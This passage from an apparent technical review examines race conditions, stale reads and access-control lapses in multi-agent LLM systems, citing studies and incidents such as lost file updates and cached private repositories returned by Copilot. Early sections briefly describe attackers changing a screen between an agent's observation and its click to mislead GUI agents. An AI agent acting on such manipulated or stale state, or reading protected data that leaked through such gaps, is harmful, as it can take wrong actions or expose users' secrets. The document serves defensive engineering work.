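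False alarms may be the bigger obstacle in everyday use. The software cancels an action after any recorded change, even one elsewhere on the page. It ignores purely cosmetic changes, such as a new background colour, but Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that refreshed advertisements and live widgets can cause needless interruptions. They didn't measure how often this happens. Each of their 14 cases involved a change that could mislead the agent, so a defence that cancelled every action would also have scored perfectly. On the financial sites in their benchmark, where prices change every few seconds, an agent that stopped after every change would get little done.

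In *Temporal UI State Inconsistency in Desktop GUI Agents*, the April study missing from Rashidi's survey, Xu (2026) tested a similar check for agents that operate a whole desktop. Across ten tasks, the agent acted an average of 6.51 seconds after the screenshot, with a range of 3.18 to 13.23 seconds. Xu's software takes a new screenshot just before the click and compares it with the old one, both around the target and across the screen. It also looks for suspicious new windows. The check takes less than 0.1 seconds. In the main experiment, it stopped the agent in all 180 trials in which another program had visibly changed the screen.

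The check did almost nothing about invisible changes. In 45 trials where a web page came to respond differently to a click but looked exactly the same, it stopped only one, and only because of unrelated flicker in the browser. A monitor inside the page, like the one Jiang and colleagues built, might record some of these changes, but Xu points out that it can't detect another program's window appearing over the browser, so a desktop agent would need both the monitor and the check.

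Xu found no false alarms in 30 trials without an attacker, but with so few trials, the true rate could still be almost 10%. The trials also used a desktop where little was changing on screen. The check cancels a click if more than 0.2% of the pixels outside the target area change noticeably. On Xu's display, that is an area about 64 pixels square, so a small animated advertisement could trigger it.

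Zheng and colleagues measured false alarms directly, but for database records rather than screens. They paired each harmful change with a harmless one. For example, before an agent publishes a data snapshot, the harmful change might be that the snapshot fails validation, and the harmless one that someone adds an audit entry to its record. A rule that blocked the action after any change in the system stopped 100% of the actions that were still safe after a harmless change. A rule that blocked it after any change to the record the agent had read stopped 80% of them. A third rule, which tested only the conditions that made the action safe, stopped none of them. None of the three rules allowed an unsafe write in the main scripted tests.

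The third rule checks only the conditions on its list. Zheng and colleagues tested it on five hazards that weren't listed, such as an approval that had expired or a file that another job had just started to use, and it missed all five. The two broader rules caught three of them. The third rule can avoid most false alarms when its designer knows exactly what makes an action safe, but a broader rule is better if the designer has overlooked a condition. The comparison also has to use the software's own record of what the agent read. When the rule for changed records relied on version numbers copied out by the models, the numbers were sometimes wrong, and 4.9% of decisions led to unsafe writes.

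### Retrying, restarting and updating

An agent may retry an action after a check blocks it. Zheng and colleagues tested four small open models in cases where a change had made the action unsafe. When the software returned only a notice that the version had changed and a possibly outdated copy of the record, the models retried the same action 48.2% of the time. The rate was 26.6% when the software supplied the current record instead, and 1.6% when the message also named the condition that had failed. The check would have blocked these retries too, but repeated retries waste time and make it more likely that an unsafe action will get through any gap in the check.

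Starting again from a fresh view of the page can make matters worse. In a November study, *One Step, Four Clocks*, Chen and Wang (2026) examine agents working on screens that keep changing. They separate four moments: the environment changes, an observation becomes available, the decision becomes final, and the application receives the action. The agent can therefore fail in four ways: it may miss information that disappears before it looks, use an old observation when a newer one is available, commit to an action that becomes wrong before it reaches the application, or act after the deadline. The total delay is not enough to tell these failures apart. In two runs, a click arrived 400 milliseconds after the agent's last observation and missed a notification that had vanished. In one run the notification vanished after the decision was final, so faster delivery might have helped, while in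 the other it vanished before the decision was final, so the agent needed a newer observation.

Most tests of agents that operate a screen miss these failures because the screen is paused while the model reasons. One of Chen and Wang's agents needed 5.3 seconds to click a notification that lasted four seconds. It succeeded in every trial with the screen paused, but never when the screen kept changing.

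They then compared three responses to a change that happens while the model is reasoning. The agent can keep its original action, restart the model with a new screenshot, or let a small program update the click position or typed text just before the action becomes final. The table gives successes out of 100 trials with one model, Qwen3.8-27B.

| What changes | Keep the action | Restart the model | Update the action |
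|---|---|---|---|
| A balloon drifts at 2 pixels per second | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| A balloon drifts at 4 pixels per second | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| A balloon jumps once, then stays still | 0 | 99 | 100 |
| A login code changes once | 0 | 98 | 100 |

Restarting added as much as 6.1 seconds, during which the balloon drifted further. At the slower balloon speed, attempts that had always succeeded always failed once restarting was added. Restarting worked only when the screen changed once and then settled. Updating took about a thousandth of a second, and it also handled the changed login code, which all ten agents had failed on in Jiang and colleagues' tests of expiring state.

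An update of this kind is safe only if the right action is still the same. In another of Chen and Wang's tasks, a trading signal reverses while the model is reasoning, and the agent should then do the opposite of what it had planned. Updating the click position wouldn't help there, or with the $700 ticket, where the button hasn't moved but the agent should no longer press it. Chen and Wang wrote a separate update rule for each task, and the writer of such a rule must know in advance which changes don't affect the decision. For prices, stock exchanges have long offered a simpler solution, the limit order, which goes through only at the stated price or better. The exchange applies the limit at the moment of the trade, so it holds however long the buyer took to decide.

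## Agents that overwrite or misread one another's work

Ticket prices and advertisements change for reasons unrelated to the agent watching them. In a team of agents, many of the changes that cause trouble come from other agents doing their ordinary work.

### A lost update in a notes file

Suppose three agents on a software project keep a shared notes file. To add a note, an agent reads the file, composes a new version and saves the whole text.

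| Time | Event | Contents of the file |
|---|---|---|
| 14:00:00 | Agent A reads the file | Two old notes |
| 14:00:10 | Agent B reads the file | Two old notes |
| 14:00:40 | A saves a version with a warning that the clean-up script deletes customer records | Two old notes and the warning |
| 14:01:05 | B saves a version with a note about a slow test | Two old notes and the slow test |
| 14:02:00 | Agent C reads the file, finds no warning and runs the script | Two old notes and the slow test |

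Both saves succeed, and nothing in this sequence produces an error. B's save deletes A's warning, but B never read the warning, so it can't detect the loss. A's prompt still contains the warning and the message confirming the save, so A continues to act as if the other agents had been warned.

B's save would have erased anything that anyone else saved in the 55 seconds after B read the file. Many editing tools shorten this gap to milliseconds. The agent names a passage and its replacement, and the tool rereads the file, swaps the passage and writes the file back. With such a tool, B's note would have joined A's warning instead of replacing it. Two edits that run at the same instant can still overwrite each other, even if they come from the same agent. Unity's *Multiple concurrent CodeEdit operations in AI Assistant can overwrite each other*, a bug report about the assistant in a game-development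 program, describes simultaneous edits to one script where only the later edit survived, sometimes without an error message.

*S-Bus* (2026), which describes a system for coordinating agents, reports a small test in which four agents wrote to one shared entry and the store kept only the last write to arrive. Work was silently lost in all 20 trials. This was almost certain with four writers and room for one value, so the test confirms that work can be lost this way but doesn't measure how often agents collide in practice.

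Meiklejohn (2026), in *Multi-Agent Systems Have a Distributed Systems Problem*, describes building an app with two instances of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The instances worked in separate copies of the project, and each wrote a migration (a file of instructions for changing the structure of a database) and numbered it 267. The two files had the same name but different contents, and the second silently replaced the first. On another occasion, an agent "fixed" a bug by undoing a change that a colleague had made on purpose. This was a different kind of fault, because the agent may well have had the latest version of the code and misunderstood why it looked that way. If so, fresher data would not have helped.

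In *Are people hitting race conditions in multi-agent LangChain setups?*, a post in a forum for users of the agent-building toolkit LangChain, a developer describes running five Claude Code agents concurrently on one web-server project. About 24% of the intended changes disappeared, including all of one agent's login routes, and the project still built without errors. The figure is anecdotal. It comes from one run, the post doesn't say how many changes were involved, and the developer was promoting Klock, a product meant to prevent these losses. It is easy to believe that the build passed, though, because a build fails when code refers to something missing, and if a whole feature is gone, there may be nothing left that refers to it.

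### Damaged settings and memory files

A lost update leaves a valid file that is missing some changes, but parallel sessions can also leave a broken file. A simple way to save a file is to empty it and then write the new contents, so a program that reads the file before the write finishes gets only a fragment.

Claude Code had this problem with the file that stores a user's settings and login details. On 26 February 2026, Anthropic released version 2.1.59, whose release notes list a fix for corruption that could wipe a user's login when several instances ran at once. The same day, Windows users of that version began seeing errors about a corrupted settings file. According to Anthropic's status notices, reproduced in IsDown's *Claude Code showing "JSON Parse error"* (2026), the new version had caused heavy competition between programs writing to the file. Anthropic released a fix within hours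 but kept monitoring corruption rates, because the failure was nondeterministic and depended on the user's environment.

One user reported in a GitHub issue that two Claude Code sessions on the same computer had corrupted a settings file 16 times in about an hour. The sessions were working on different projects, but both wrote to the same file in the user's home folder. Claude Code detected the damage each time and restored a backup. But the backup contained an outdated list of enabled features, so a remote-control function stopped working, and anything written since the backup was lost.

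In *RFC*, outside contributor 4RH1T3CT0R7 examined the program's code and reported that version 2.1.59 already contained the standard protections. It used a lock so that only one session could write at a time, and it replaced the file in one atomic step. However, if a session couldn't get the lock, it wrote without it, and if the atomic replacement failed on Windows, the session wrote to the file directly. Both failures are most likely when several sessions try to write to the file at once, which is the situation the protections were meant to handle. The contributor linked the race to more than 30 open issues, with reports going back to June 2025, though that count is the contributor's and not the maintainers'.

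Later release notes from Anthropic show the same pattern in other files. A version from 7 March fixed a bug where two branches of one conversation shared a plan file, so edits in one branch overwrote those in the other. It also fixed a bug where installed plug-ins were lost when several instances were running.

Other companies' agents have had similar faults. According to a code review on GitHub, the memory tool in Gemini CLI, Google's command-line agent, could lose data if something else changed the memory file while the tool was working. Monperrus, a software researcher, describes a case in the code editor Antigravity where autosave saved a new file as empty before the agent had written anything to it. The agent then saw that the file existed and skipped the rest of its write, so the text it had generated was lost.

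For safety, the most worrying of these reports is lindz0's *Config file race condition when running multiple CLI sessions simultaneously*, which concerns GitHub's Copilot CLI. It describes one session adding a trusted folder and another adding a web address that the agent may visit, with only the later change surviving. Losing a new permission is merely annoying, but the same sequence could restore one that the user has revoked. If a user removes a trusted folder in one session, and another session then saves its older copy of the settings, the folder becomes trusted again.

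### Which writes are safe to repeat or reorder

Scaffolds often retry a write after a dropped connection, without knowing whether the first attempt succeeded. Delays can also make writes arrive out of order. The harm depends on the kind of write. Lyu and colleagues distinguish blind writes, which set a value regardless of what was there, from read-modify-writes, whose result depends on the existing contents. They count appending as a read-modify-write, but the table lists it separately because it tolerates reordering better than most others do.

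| Kind of write | Example | Safe to repeat? | Safe to reorder? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blind overwrite | Set a support ticket to "closed" | Yes, unless someone has changed it since | No, because the last to arrive wins |
| Append | Add a line to a log | No, because the line appears twice | Yes, if each line makes sense on its own |
| Read-modify-write inside the store | Tell a database to add 1 to a counter | No, because the counter rises twice | Yes, if every change is an addition |
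| Read-modify-write by the agent | Read a file, edit it and save the whole text | No, if someone else has saved since | No |

If each append carries a unique number, a store can ignore duplicates, which makes appends safe to repeat. The store can also handle a late overwrite if it has a record of the intended order. For example, if the ticket should end up "reopened" and already has that value, the store can discard the older "closed" write when it arrives late.

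An agent's whole-file save is easy to mistake for a blind overwrite because the command contains a complete new text and usually doesn't include the version it was based on. The file system therefore can't detect that the text depends on something the agent read earlier, which is why B's save went through in the notes example.

Even a true blind overwrite is safe to repeat only while its value is still correct. In the Amazon outage of October 2025, an outdated check let old address records replace newer ones. According to AWS, a planning program regularly produced new plans that assigned servers to addresses. Three independent workers, in separate groups of data centres, applied these plans to a list of addresses. The workers were conventional automation, not language models. Each worker replaced the plan for an address in a single transaction, so no address could end up with a mix of two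 plans.

Checking the plan's age once at the start was usually enough, because workers got through the list quickly. On the night of the outage, one worker had to retry several addresses and fell far behind. As a result, the clean-up process treated its plan as obsolete and deleted it just after it had gone into use.

The deletion also left the records in a state that none of the three redundant workers could update, so engineers had to step in. They restored the records after about two and a half hours. By then the failure had spread to other services, and the disruption didn't fully end until more than 14 hours after it began. AWS switched off the automation worldwide until it could fix the race.

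An agent can easily act on an outdated check. If it confirms at the start that its instructions are current and then spends an hour changing 50 files, the instructions may have changed by the time it reaches the last few. Making each write atomic wouldn't prevent this.

### When nobody overwrites anything

In Lyu and colleagues' cluster, agent A was repairing three services that ran a bad software image. Agent B copied the image of one of them, geo, before A had repaired it. The resulting trial copy, which engineers call a canary, was faulty even though neither agent had overwritten the other's work.

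| Seconds | Event | A's picture of the cluster | B's picture of the cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 4.5 | A lists the services | Three services need repair | None yet |
| 4.5 | B reads the name of geo's image | Three services need repair | geo runs this image |
| 6.1 | B creates the canary from that image | Three services need repair (now wrong: there are four) | The canary matches geo |
| 8.2 | A repairs the three services | Everything is repaired (wrong) | The canary matches geo (now wrong) |

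The result matches no serial order of the two jobs. B read the bad image, so B would have to run before A's repair. But A's list didn't contain the canary, so A would have to run before B created it. If either job had finished before the other started, the canary would have ended up on the good image, because B would have copied that image after A's repair, or A would have found the canary on its list and repaired it with the others.

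A common precaution is to give each agent its own files to change. Lyu and colleagues note that Claude Code's agent teams get such instructions. The two agents in the cluster were already following that rule, since A changed only existing services and B only created a new one. The rule prevents agents from overwriting each other, but it doesn't stop one agent from changing something another has read. B's canary was wrong because of a change to geo, which B never modified. The same thing happens in a code repository if one agent renames a function in its own file while another writes a call to the old name in a different file.

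Lyu and colleagues argue that no stronger model would have acted differently, because every read was accurate when the agent made it and every write was justified by what the agent had read. This is true up to 8.2 seconds. But A's final check listed the canary, and a better model might have been suspicious enough to look at which image the canary was running and catch the error afterwards.

Across ten pairs of tasks, agents that ran at the same time without coordination reached an acceptable final state in only 13% of trials. A final state counted as acceptable if one of the two serial orders could have produced it. The original tasks came from two benchmarks in which tasks never touch the same items, so Lyu and colleagues wrote a conflicting partner for each. The 13% shows how badly uncoordinated agents do when their work overlaps, but not how often it overlaps. (Their own system, CoAgent,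 instead notifies an agent when something it has read changes.)

### When a note becomes visible

In many agent systems, agents leave facts, plans and conclusions for one another in a shared memory. Yu and colleagues compare two designs. With one common pool, agents can easily reuse each other's findings, but they can also overwrite them or read outdated ones. If each agent has its own memory and shares parts of it, overwriting is less of a problem, but the copies become inconsistent. Most systems fall between the two.

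In either design, a write can succeed before every agent can see it, and the order in which writes become visible also matters. Suppose an agent updates the description of a data format and then posts a message that the description is final. If the message reaches another agent before the update does, that agent will build on the old format, believing it is final. Processors have precise rules about the order in which one processor's writes become visible to another. Yu and colleagues explain that such rules are harder to write for agents, because one note's dependence on another is usually implicit, and two notes can conflict in meaning without sharing any text.

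Whether one agent sees another's write can depend on how quickly each model responds. In the experiments in *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents* (2026), agents worked in rounds, and the software called all of them at the same time. It took no common snapshot of the memory at the start of a round, and it made each write visible as soon as it processed that agent's response. An agent that took longer to respond could therefore see what a faster partner had written in the same round, but the faster agent had read the memory too early to see the slower agent's write.

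A memory system's own maintenance steps can also interfere with one another, depending on their order. *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) finds this problem in MemClaw, a memory service already in use. MemClaw removes duplicates as soon as a note arrives but looks for contradictions later, in the background, so it can discard a note before checking whether it contradicts an earlier one. This could be a particular problem for corrections, which often resemble what they correct. For example, the correction "The release is on Thursday" differs from the original "The release is on Tuesday" by one word. If the service treats the correction as a duplicate, it keeps the old date, and the agent that sent the correction may assume that the error is fixed.

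### Corrections that arrive after the note has been used

Even if the correction gets through, another agent may already have built something on the old note. *Fresh Memory, Stale Plans* (Chen, Wang and Brinton, 2026) gives the example of a planner that stores a plan to ship an order. The customer then cancels. A second agent retrieves the latest plan and the latest requirement, which is the cancellation, and ships the order anyway. Everything it retrieved was up to date, but the plan was based on a requirement that no longer applied.

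They express the difference with three versions of each item *x* that matters to an action *a*. *F*ₐ(*x*) is the version on which the plan was based, *C*ₐ(*x*) is the version the acting agent now holds, and *H*(*x*) is the version held by the item's owner. An ordinary freshness check tests whether

*C*ₐ(*x*) = *H*(*x*).

To know that the plan is still sound, the system needs to test whether

*F*ₐ(*x*) = *H*(*x*).

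In the shipping example, the plan was based on version 3 but the other two values are version 4, so the order passes the first test and fails the second. The acting agent can run the second test only if someone recorded which version the planner used.

In 30 trials with teams of five agents, Chen and colleagues changed a requirement after the planning stage. With only a freshness check, the team acted on the outdated plan all 30 times. When the software recorded each plan's inputs and compared them with the current versions, the team noticed the change, made a new plan and finished the job correctly every time. The 30 failures don't indicate how often this happens in practice, since the experimenters inserted a change in every trial and the freshness check never examined the plan. In a separate test that isolates the cause more clearly, an existing conflict checker found none of 30 such conflicts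 when it had only the acting agent's own reads, but found all 30 when given the input versions the inherited plan was based on.

The same problem affects conclusions that an agent stores for later. In *When Does a Memory Descendant Need Repair?* (Chae, Luo and colleagues, 2026), an assistant received 24 facts about fictional suppliers, six of them wrong, and stored the conclusions it drew from them. The experimenters corrected each wrong fact 20 steps after it arrived. When an outdated conclusion remained in memory after the correction, the assistant answered 90.7% of test questions correctly. Removing the conclusion raised this to 99.6%. Replacing it with an unrelated statement of the same length gave 99.1%, so the conclusion's content caused the loss, rather than the extra text.

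Reworking everything that depended on a wrong fact would be safe but wasteful. Suppose an order can go ahead if either of two suppliers is certified, and the memory lists both as certified. If one of those entries is wrong, the order can still go ahead. In Chae and colleagues' tests, only about a quarter of the conclusions downstream of a corrected fact needed repair. They had a language model note which memories supported each conclusion when it was formed. In the longest chains of reasoning, these notes covered only about half of all the downstream conclusions, but at least 95% of the ones that had become wrong. Randomly chosen links of the same number and accuracy found about two-thirds of the wrong conclusions.

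These results suggest that software can sometimes trace what a model's conclusion depends on, if the support is recorded when the model reaches the conclusion. But the facts in the main tests were simple yes-or-no statements, and the model that recorded the support was given the exact rule behind each conclusion. An agent that reads 40 messages and writes "the team seems unhappy with the new design" has no such rule.

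A memory system may keep supplying a fact even after it has been marked as outdated. *Revoked but Still Authoritative* (2026) tested five agent-memory systems that allowed facts to be marked as revoked, and none withheld revoked facts in every case. Agents retrieved outdated policies and took unsafe actions because of them, even when the prompt explicitly prohibited those actions. In one system, a single retrieval setting determined whether the agent behaved safely. The error also persisted when an agent wrote what it had learned back into memory. An agent could not protect itself by querying the same store again, because that was not an independent check.

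## Logs and memories that become readable before they are protected

Once someone has read a secret, no one can take it back the way they could correct a wrong fact in shared memory. In the redundancy example, the background program restricted the summary 20 seconds after agent B had read it.

Four kinds of fault cause leaks like this. They may look the same to the person whose data leaks, but they need different fixes, and not all of them are race conditions.

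| Fault | Example | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Content is stored before its protection | A log line contains a password until a clean-up program removes it | Protect the content first, or save content and protection in one atomic step |
| New content falls under an outdated access list | A former team member reads a note that someone added after the member's removal | Check readers against a list at least as recent as the content |
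| A reply goes to the wrong session | One customer's data appears on another customer's screen | Keep sessions apart, and check who owns the data before delivering it |
| A copy outlives a restriction | A search tool returns a page that its owner has since made private | Check the original's permissions at every read, or keep track of the copies |

### Content stored before its protection

A scaffold may log prompts and tool results, which can contain passwords or personal details, and rely on another program to redact them later. Suppose that program runs every five minutes, and a monitoring agent reads new log lines once a minute. The monitor sees a redacted line only if the scaffold wrote it between the monitor's last read before a redaction run and the run itself. That window covers at most one minute in every five, so if lines are written at a steady rate, the monitor reads at least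 80% of them unredacted. If it copies a password into a report, redacting the log afterwards doesn't remove the password from the report.

The scaffold can avoid this by redacting text before storing it. *Collaborative Memory* (Rezazadeh, Li and colleagues, 2025) proposes this for a memory shared by several users and their agents. A "write policy" processes each output before it enters memory, and may anonymise names, redact sensitive details or refuse to store certain content. The scaffold can also store each item as restricted and open it to more readers once a check has finished.

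The order also determines what happens if the checking program crashes. Notes that start out open stay open, and probably nobody notices, but if they start out restricted, colleagues can't find them and will soon complain.

Protecting a note before it becomes readable makes writes slower. MemClaw, the memory service described in *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, has a mode that fully processes each note before confirming the write. In one busy test of this mode, half of the writes took more than 1.8 seconds and about one in a hundred took over 19 seconds, but each note was searchable as soon as its write finished. MemClaw's background search for contradictions took about six seconds to mark the older of two conflicting notes as outdated. A privacy check at that later stage would leave a sensitive note readable for a similar time. For an agent that reasons for a minute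 between actions, an extra two seconds per write is usually a small delay to accept for closing that gap.

### New content under an outdated access list

Even if a note has the right access list from the start, the system may check readers against an old copy of the list. Google's engineers call this the "new enemy" problem. *Zanzibar* (Pang, Caceres and colleagues, 2019) describes the system that stores permissions for Google Drive, Photos, YouTube and other services. It keeps copies of more than two trillion permission records in over 30 places around the world, so that each check can use a nearby copy, which may be several seconds out of date.

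"Zanzibar: Google's Consistent, Global Authorization System" gives two examples of how someone could read content added after they lost access. In the first, Alice removes Bob from a folder's access list, then asks Charlie to move new documents into the folder, where they inherit its list. Bob may be able to see the new documents if the system ignores the order of these two changes. In the second, Alice removes Bob from a document's access list, then asks Charlie to add new text. Bob can read the text if the system checks him against a copy of the list from before his removal.

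Alice did nothing wrong in either case, since she removed Bob before the new material existed. The system can't detect that Charlie's change depended on hers, because she may have asked him in person or by email.

Zanzibar solves the problem with timestamps and tokens. The underlying database gives every change a timestamp, and a change always has a lower timestamp than any change it led to. Before saving new content, the application gets a consistency token, which Google calls a zookie, from Zanzibar. The token contains the current timestamp, and the application saves it with the content in one atomic write. When someone later tries to read the content, the application sends the token with the permission check, and Zanzibar must use permissions at least as recent as the token's timestamp.

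Let *T*ᵣ be the timestamp of Bob's removal, *T*꜀ the timestamp in the token for the new text, and *T* the moment whose permissions the check uses. Alice removed Bob before Charlie added the text, so *T*ᵣ < *T*꜀. The token requires *T* ≥ *T*꜀. Therefore

*T*ᵣ < *T*꜀ ≤ *T*,

and the check takes Bob's removal into account.

In the folder example, consistent timestamps are enough to stop Bob from gaining access through the folder. If the check uses permissions from before the move, the documents haven't yet inherited the folder's access list, so it gives Bob no access to them. If the check uses permissions from after the move, the list already excludes Bob, because he was removed before the move.

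The same thing can happen in a notebook that several agents share if its software checks access lists against a local copy that runs 15 seconds behind.

| Time | Event | Local copy is current up to |
|---|---|---|
| 09:00:00 | An administrator removes agent B from the notebook's access list | 08:59:45 |
| 09:00:02 | The administrator tells agent A that the notebook is ready for the salary figures | 08:59:47 |
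| 09:00:10 | A saves the figures, with a token for 09:00:10 | 08:59:55 |
| 09:00:12 | B asks to read the new note | 08:59:57 |

Without the token, the software checks the local copy, where B is still on the list, and shows B the salaries. With the token, the check needs permissions from 09:00:10 or later, so the software can't use that copy. It has to wait for an update or query the main database, and then it refuses B.

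The notebook could avoid tokens by checking permissions against the main database every time, which is the simplest solution for a small team with a single database. Google rejected this approach because every check would have to wait for distant data centres and would fail if they were unreachable. With tokens, most checks can still use a nearby copy. Pang and colleagues report that checks with tokens more than ten seconds old outnumbered those with newer tokens by about a hundred to one. Agents that read each other's notes within seconds of writing would need fresh permissions more often, so a smaller share of their checks could use a nearby copy.

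A token can't fix an access list that includes readers it shouldn't. In the redundancy example, a fully up-to-date check would still have let B in. A token also has little effect on older content. B might still be able to open last week's notes for a few seconds after being removed, because the tokens on those notes are a week old. This does less harm, since B could have read the notes before the removal.

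### Replies delivered to the wrong session

In March 2023, some ChatGPT users saw the titles of other people's conversations. OpenAI traced this to redis-py, an open-source library that its servers used to fetch stored user information. The servers shared a pool of connections, and each connection handled requests and replies as two queues. If a server cancelled a request after sending it but before collecting the reply, the reply stayed in the connection, and the next request could receive it, even if that request was for a different user.

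Usually the leftover reply was the wrong type of data and caused an error, but sometimes the type matched and the server accepted a reply that belonged to someone else. At 1 a.m. Pacific time on 20 March, OpenAI made a change that sharply increased the number of cancelled requests. During the next nine hours, the fault may have exposed payment-related details of 1.2% of the ChatGPT Plus subscribers who were active. These included names, email and payment addresses, and the last four digits and expiry dates of credit cards. OpenAI believed that the number of subscribers whose details someone else saw was extremely low.

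This was a race condition, because the leak depended on whether a cancellation came between sending a request and collecting its reply. It occurred in conventional server software and didn't involve an agent. Besides helping to repair the library, OpenAI added a check that the returned data belongs to the user who requested it. That check would stop a misdelivered reply whatever the cause.

A similar flaw later appeared in software that agents do use. The Model Context Protocol is a standard way to connect agents to tools, and its official TypeScript library helps developers build the servers that provide those tools. GitHub's *GHSA-345P-7CG4-V4C7* (2026), a security advisory from February, describes two ways in which a server built with the library could send one client's data to another:

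- Clients number their requests, and by default each starts from zero. If a server used one connection handler for several clients, two of them could send requests with the same number at the same time. The later request replaced the earlier one in the handler's records, and a reply went to the wrong client.
- If a server attached one server object to several clients' connections, each new connection silently replaced the last as the place to send messages. Progress updates and questions could then go to a different client from the one whose request the server was handling.

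The flaw was caused by missing isolation between clients, although the advisory classes it as a race condition and the main leaks do require overlapping requests. The server relied on request numbers to tell clients apart, but those numbers were unique only within one client. Servers that created new objects for each client were safe even when requests overlapped. Version 1.26.0 raises an error if a server tries to reuse these objects, rather than trying to manage the timing. The advisory doesn't mention anyone whose data leaked.

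Such a reply might do more damage if it reached an agent than if it reached a person. A person who sees a stranger's conversation title will probably realise that something is wrong, but an agent that asks for one customer's file and receives another's may accept it as the right one, act on it and save it to memory.

### Copies that outlive a restriction

The security company Lasso made one of its code repositories public by mistake and soon made it private again. Visitors to GitHub could no longer open it, but Microsoft's Copilot assistant could still return its contents. Lasso's *Wayback Copilot* (2025) attributes this to the search engine Bing, which had saved a copy while the repository was public. Lasso then looked for other repositories that had been public at some point in 2024 but no longer were, and retrieved content from 20,580 of them through Bing's cache. These repositories belonged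 to 16,290 organisations, and the cached pages contained more than 300 private access keys and similar secrets.

Microsoft rated the problem as low severity and considered the caching acceptable, but within two weeks it removed Bing's links to cached pages and blocked public access to the pages. Copilot could still open them. In January 2025, after this fix, Lasso used Copilot to recover code from another repository that had been taken down. The figure of 20,580 counts what was in the cache, and Lasso gives only individual examples of Copilot returning such content.

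The copies remained available for months and no two operations had to overlap, so this wasn't a race. Microsoft's view has some merit, because anyone could have copied the repositories while they were public. But an owner who notices a mistake after an hour can reasonably hope that few people saw it, and an assistant that keeps answering questions from a saved copy greatly increases the exposure.

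None of these incidents involved one language-model agent reading another's note before the note was protected, and no public report appears to document such a leak or any other case in which agents exposed protected data because their writes took effect in the wrong order. The lack of reports is weak evidence that such leaks don't happen, because few people have looked. *AIM* (2026), which describes a memory service that automatically sorts private from shared information, found no benchmark that tested this sorting or whether memory stays intact when several agents update it at once. A brief exposure also leaves little trace unless the system records every read.

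### Access control in agents' shared memory

*Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents*, a March 2026 survey, found that current frameworks either let all agents read everything or give each agent a separate memory. Sharing everything leaks private information, and separate memories stop agents from learning from one another. The survey calls access lists for natural-language notes "a natural but unexplored solution", although Rezazadeh and colleagues had published a design with access controls ten months earlier. Some basic choices remain open. Yu and colleagues ask, for example, whether a permission should apply to a whole document, a passage or a single record. If it applies to the whole document, a single sensitive line must either be exposed or cause every other note in the document to be hidden with it.

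Wang, Yan and colleagues (2026) built MAP-Graph, the newest of the three designs compared in the table, to track where each memory came from.

| Design | When an agent writes | When an agent reads | If someone later restricts a source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collaborative Memory | Records which agents and resources contributed, and can redact content | Compares that record with current permissions | Summaries also become unreadable, if the record of sources is complete |
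| MemClaw | Stores the intended audience with each note | Should check the audience on every route to the note | Can trace a summary to its sources, but its developers didn't test whether access changes |
| MAP-Graph | Limits a summary to readers who may see all its sources | Checks the summary's own readers and its direct sources | Direct summaries lose access at once, but more distant ones may not |

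Collaborative Memory has the most precise rule for reading. Let A(*m*) be the agents that contributed to a memory *m*, and R(*m*) the resources, such as documents or databases, that they used to create it. Let A(*u*, *t*) be the agents that user *u* may use at time *t*, and R(*a*, *t*) the resources that agent *a* may access at that time. When agent *a* works for user *u*, it can read *m* only if

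A(*m*) ⊆ A(*u*, *t*) and R(*m*) ⊆ R(*a*, *t*).

The user must currently be allowed to use every agent that contributed to the memory, and the agent must currently be allowed to access everything that went into it.

This rule would have prevented the leak in the redundancy example. The summary's record would have listed the restricted document, which agent B has no right to open, so B couldn't have read the summary at any point, with or without the background program. Once the administrator had withdrawn agent A's access to the document, A couldn't have read its own summary either.

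The rule assumes that the system knows the permissions at time *t*. If it consults a copy that is several seconds old, the new enemy problem returns, so a design like this would also need something like Google's tokens. The rule also depends on an accurate R(*m*), which Rezazadeh and colleagues define as the resources accessed while creating the memory. If an agent writes a new note after reading A's summary, without opening the document, the new note's record must still list the document. Otherwise, people who couldn't read the summary can read the new note.

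MemClaw's developers tested whether their service enforced its rules. In each of four groups of six agents, one agent stored two secrets, one for the group and one for itself. Every agent then searched for every secret. Of the 164 searches that should have found nothing, 72 (44%) returned the secret. Of the 28 searches that should have returned a secret, four missed it. In a separate experiment, agents from outside the group ran 80 searches and found none of the notes they looked for, so the leak rate evidently depends on how the service is used.

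Any agent that knew a note's identifier could also fetch the note directly, even if it belonged to another group. The lookup checked only which customer the agent belonged to and didn't use the agent's identity, which the service also had. The developers fixed this the next day, and in a new test, all 36 attempts by agents without the necessary rights failed. They don't report a fix for the search problem.

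These were failures of enforcement, not races, because the secrets had been in place for some time before anyone searched for them. The results still matter for timing, because a consistency token or an atomic write protects a note only if every route to it includes a permission check, and one route in this service had only a partial check.

### Summaries of restricted or deleted sources

MAP-Graph lets an agent read a summary only if that agent may read all of its sources. If agents A and C may read one document and agents C and D may read another, only C may read a summary of both. When no agent may read all the sources, only the agent that wrote the summary can read it.

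This is safe but can quickly make shared memory less useful. If each of ten sources is open to a random 80% of agents, only about 11% (0.8¹⁰) could read a summary of all ten. The summary may also be harmless, such as a note that the budget is on schedule. An automatic rule can't identify harmless summaries, so someone has to decide when to widen the audience.

MAP-Graph is less strict about missing information. If none of a summary's sources has a recorded audience, every agent on the task can read the summary. Failing to label the sources therefore exposes the summary, which is the same weakness as storing notes open and restricting them later.

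When someone revokes access to a source, MAP-Graph immediately updates the memories that refer to it directly. It detects memories that derive from the source indirectly only when it next traces their origins. The tracing lowers their trust score, which affects their ranking, but the permission check covers only a memory's own audience and direct sources. A summary of a summary may therefore rank lower but remain readable. A separate check stops agents from using such a memory to justify a high-risk action, but by then an agent has already read it.

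Wang and colleagues tested the system on 2,700 artificial tasks. It succeeded on 95% of them, though a safe refusal could count as success, and chose exactly the right response on 73%. A version without the permission filter was more useful overall, but all the unauthorized reads they observed occurred in it. A developer who measured only task success might have preferred that version. The agents took turns in a fixed order, so the tests don't show what happens if someone revokes access while another agent is writing a summary.

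Deletion is stricter than restriction because the information is supposed to disappear. Ding and colleagues propose that a deletion should reach everything derived from the deleted item, and that agents should not widen the audience for information as they process it. An agent that forgets everything after each task meets both requirements automatically, but an agent with a lasting memory needs software to enforce them.

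The rule for deleting conclusions also differs from the rule for correcting them. In Chae and colleagues' experiments, most conclusions that depended on a wrong fact could stay because they were still true. If a customer asks a company to delete a medical detail, a conclusion that reveals the detail must be deleted even if it is true. Deleting it can conflict with keeping good records. MAP-Graph marks affected memories instead of deleting them so that an auditor can see what happened, which leaves the text in the audit trail.

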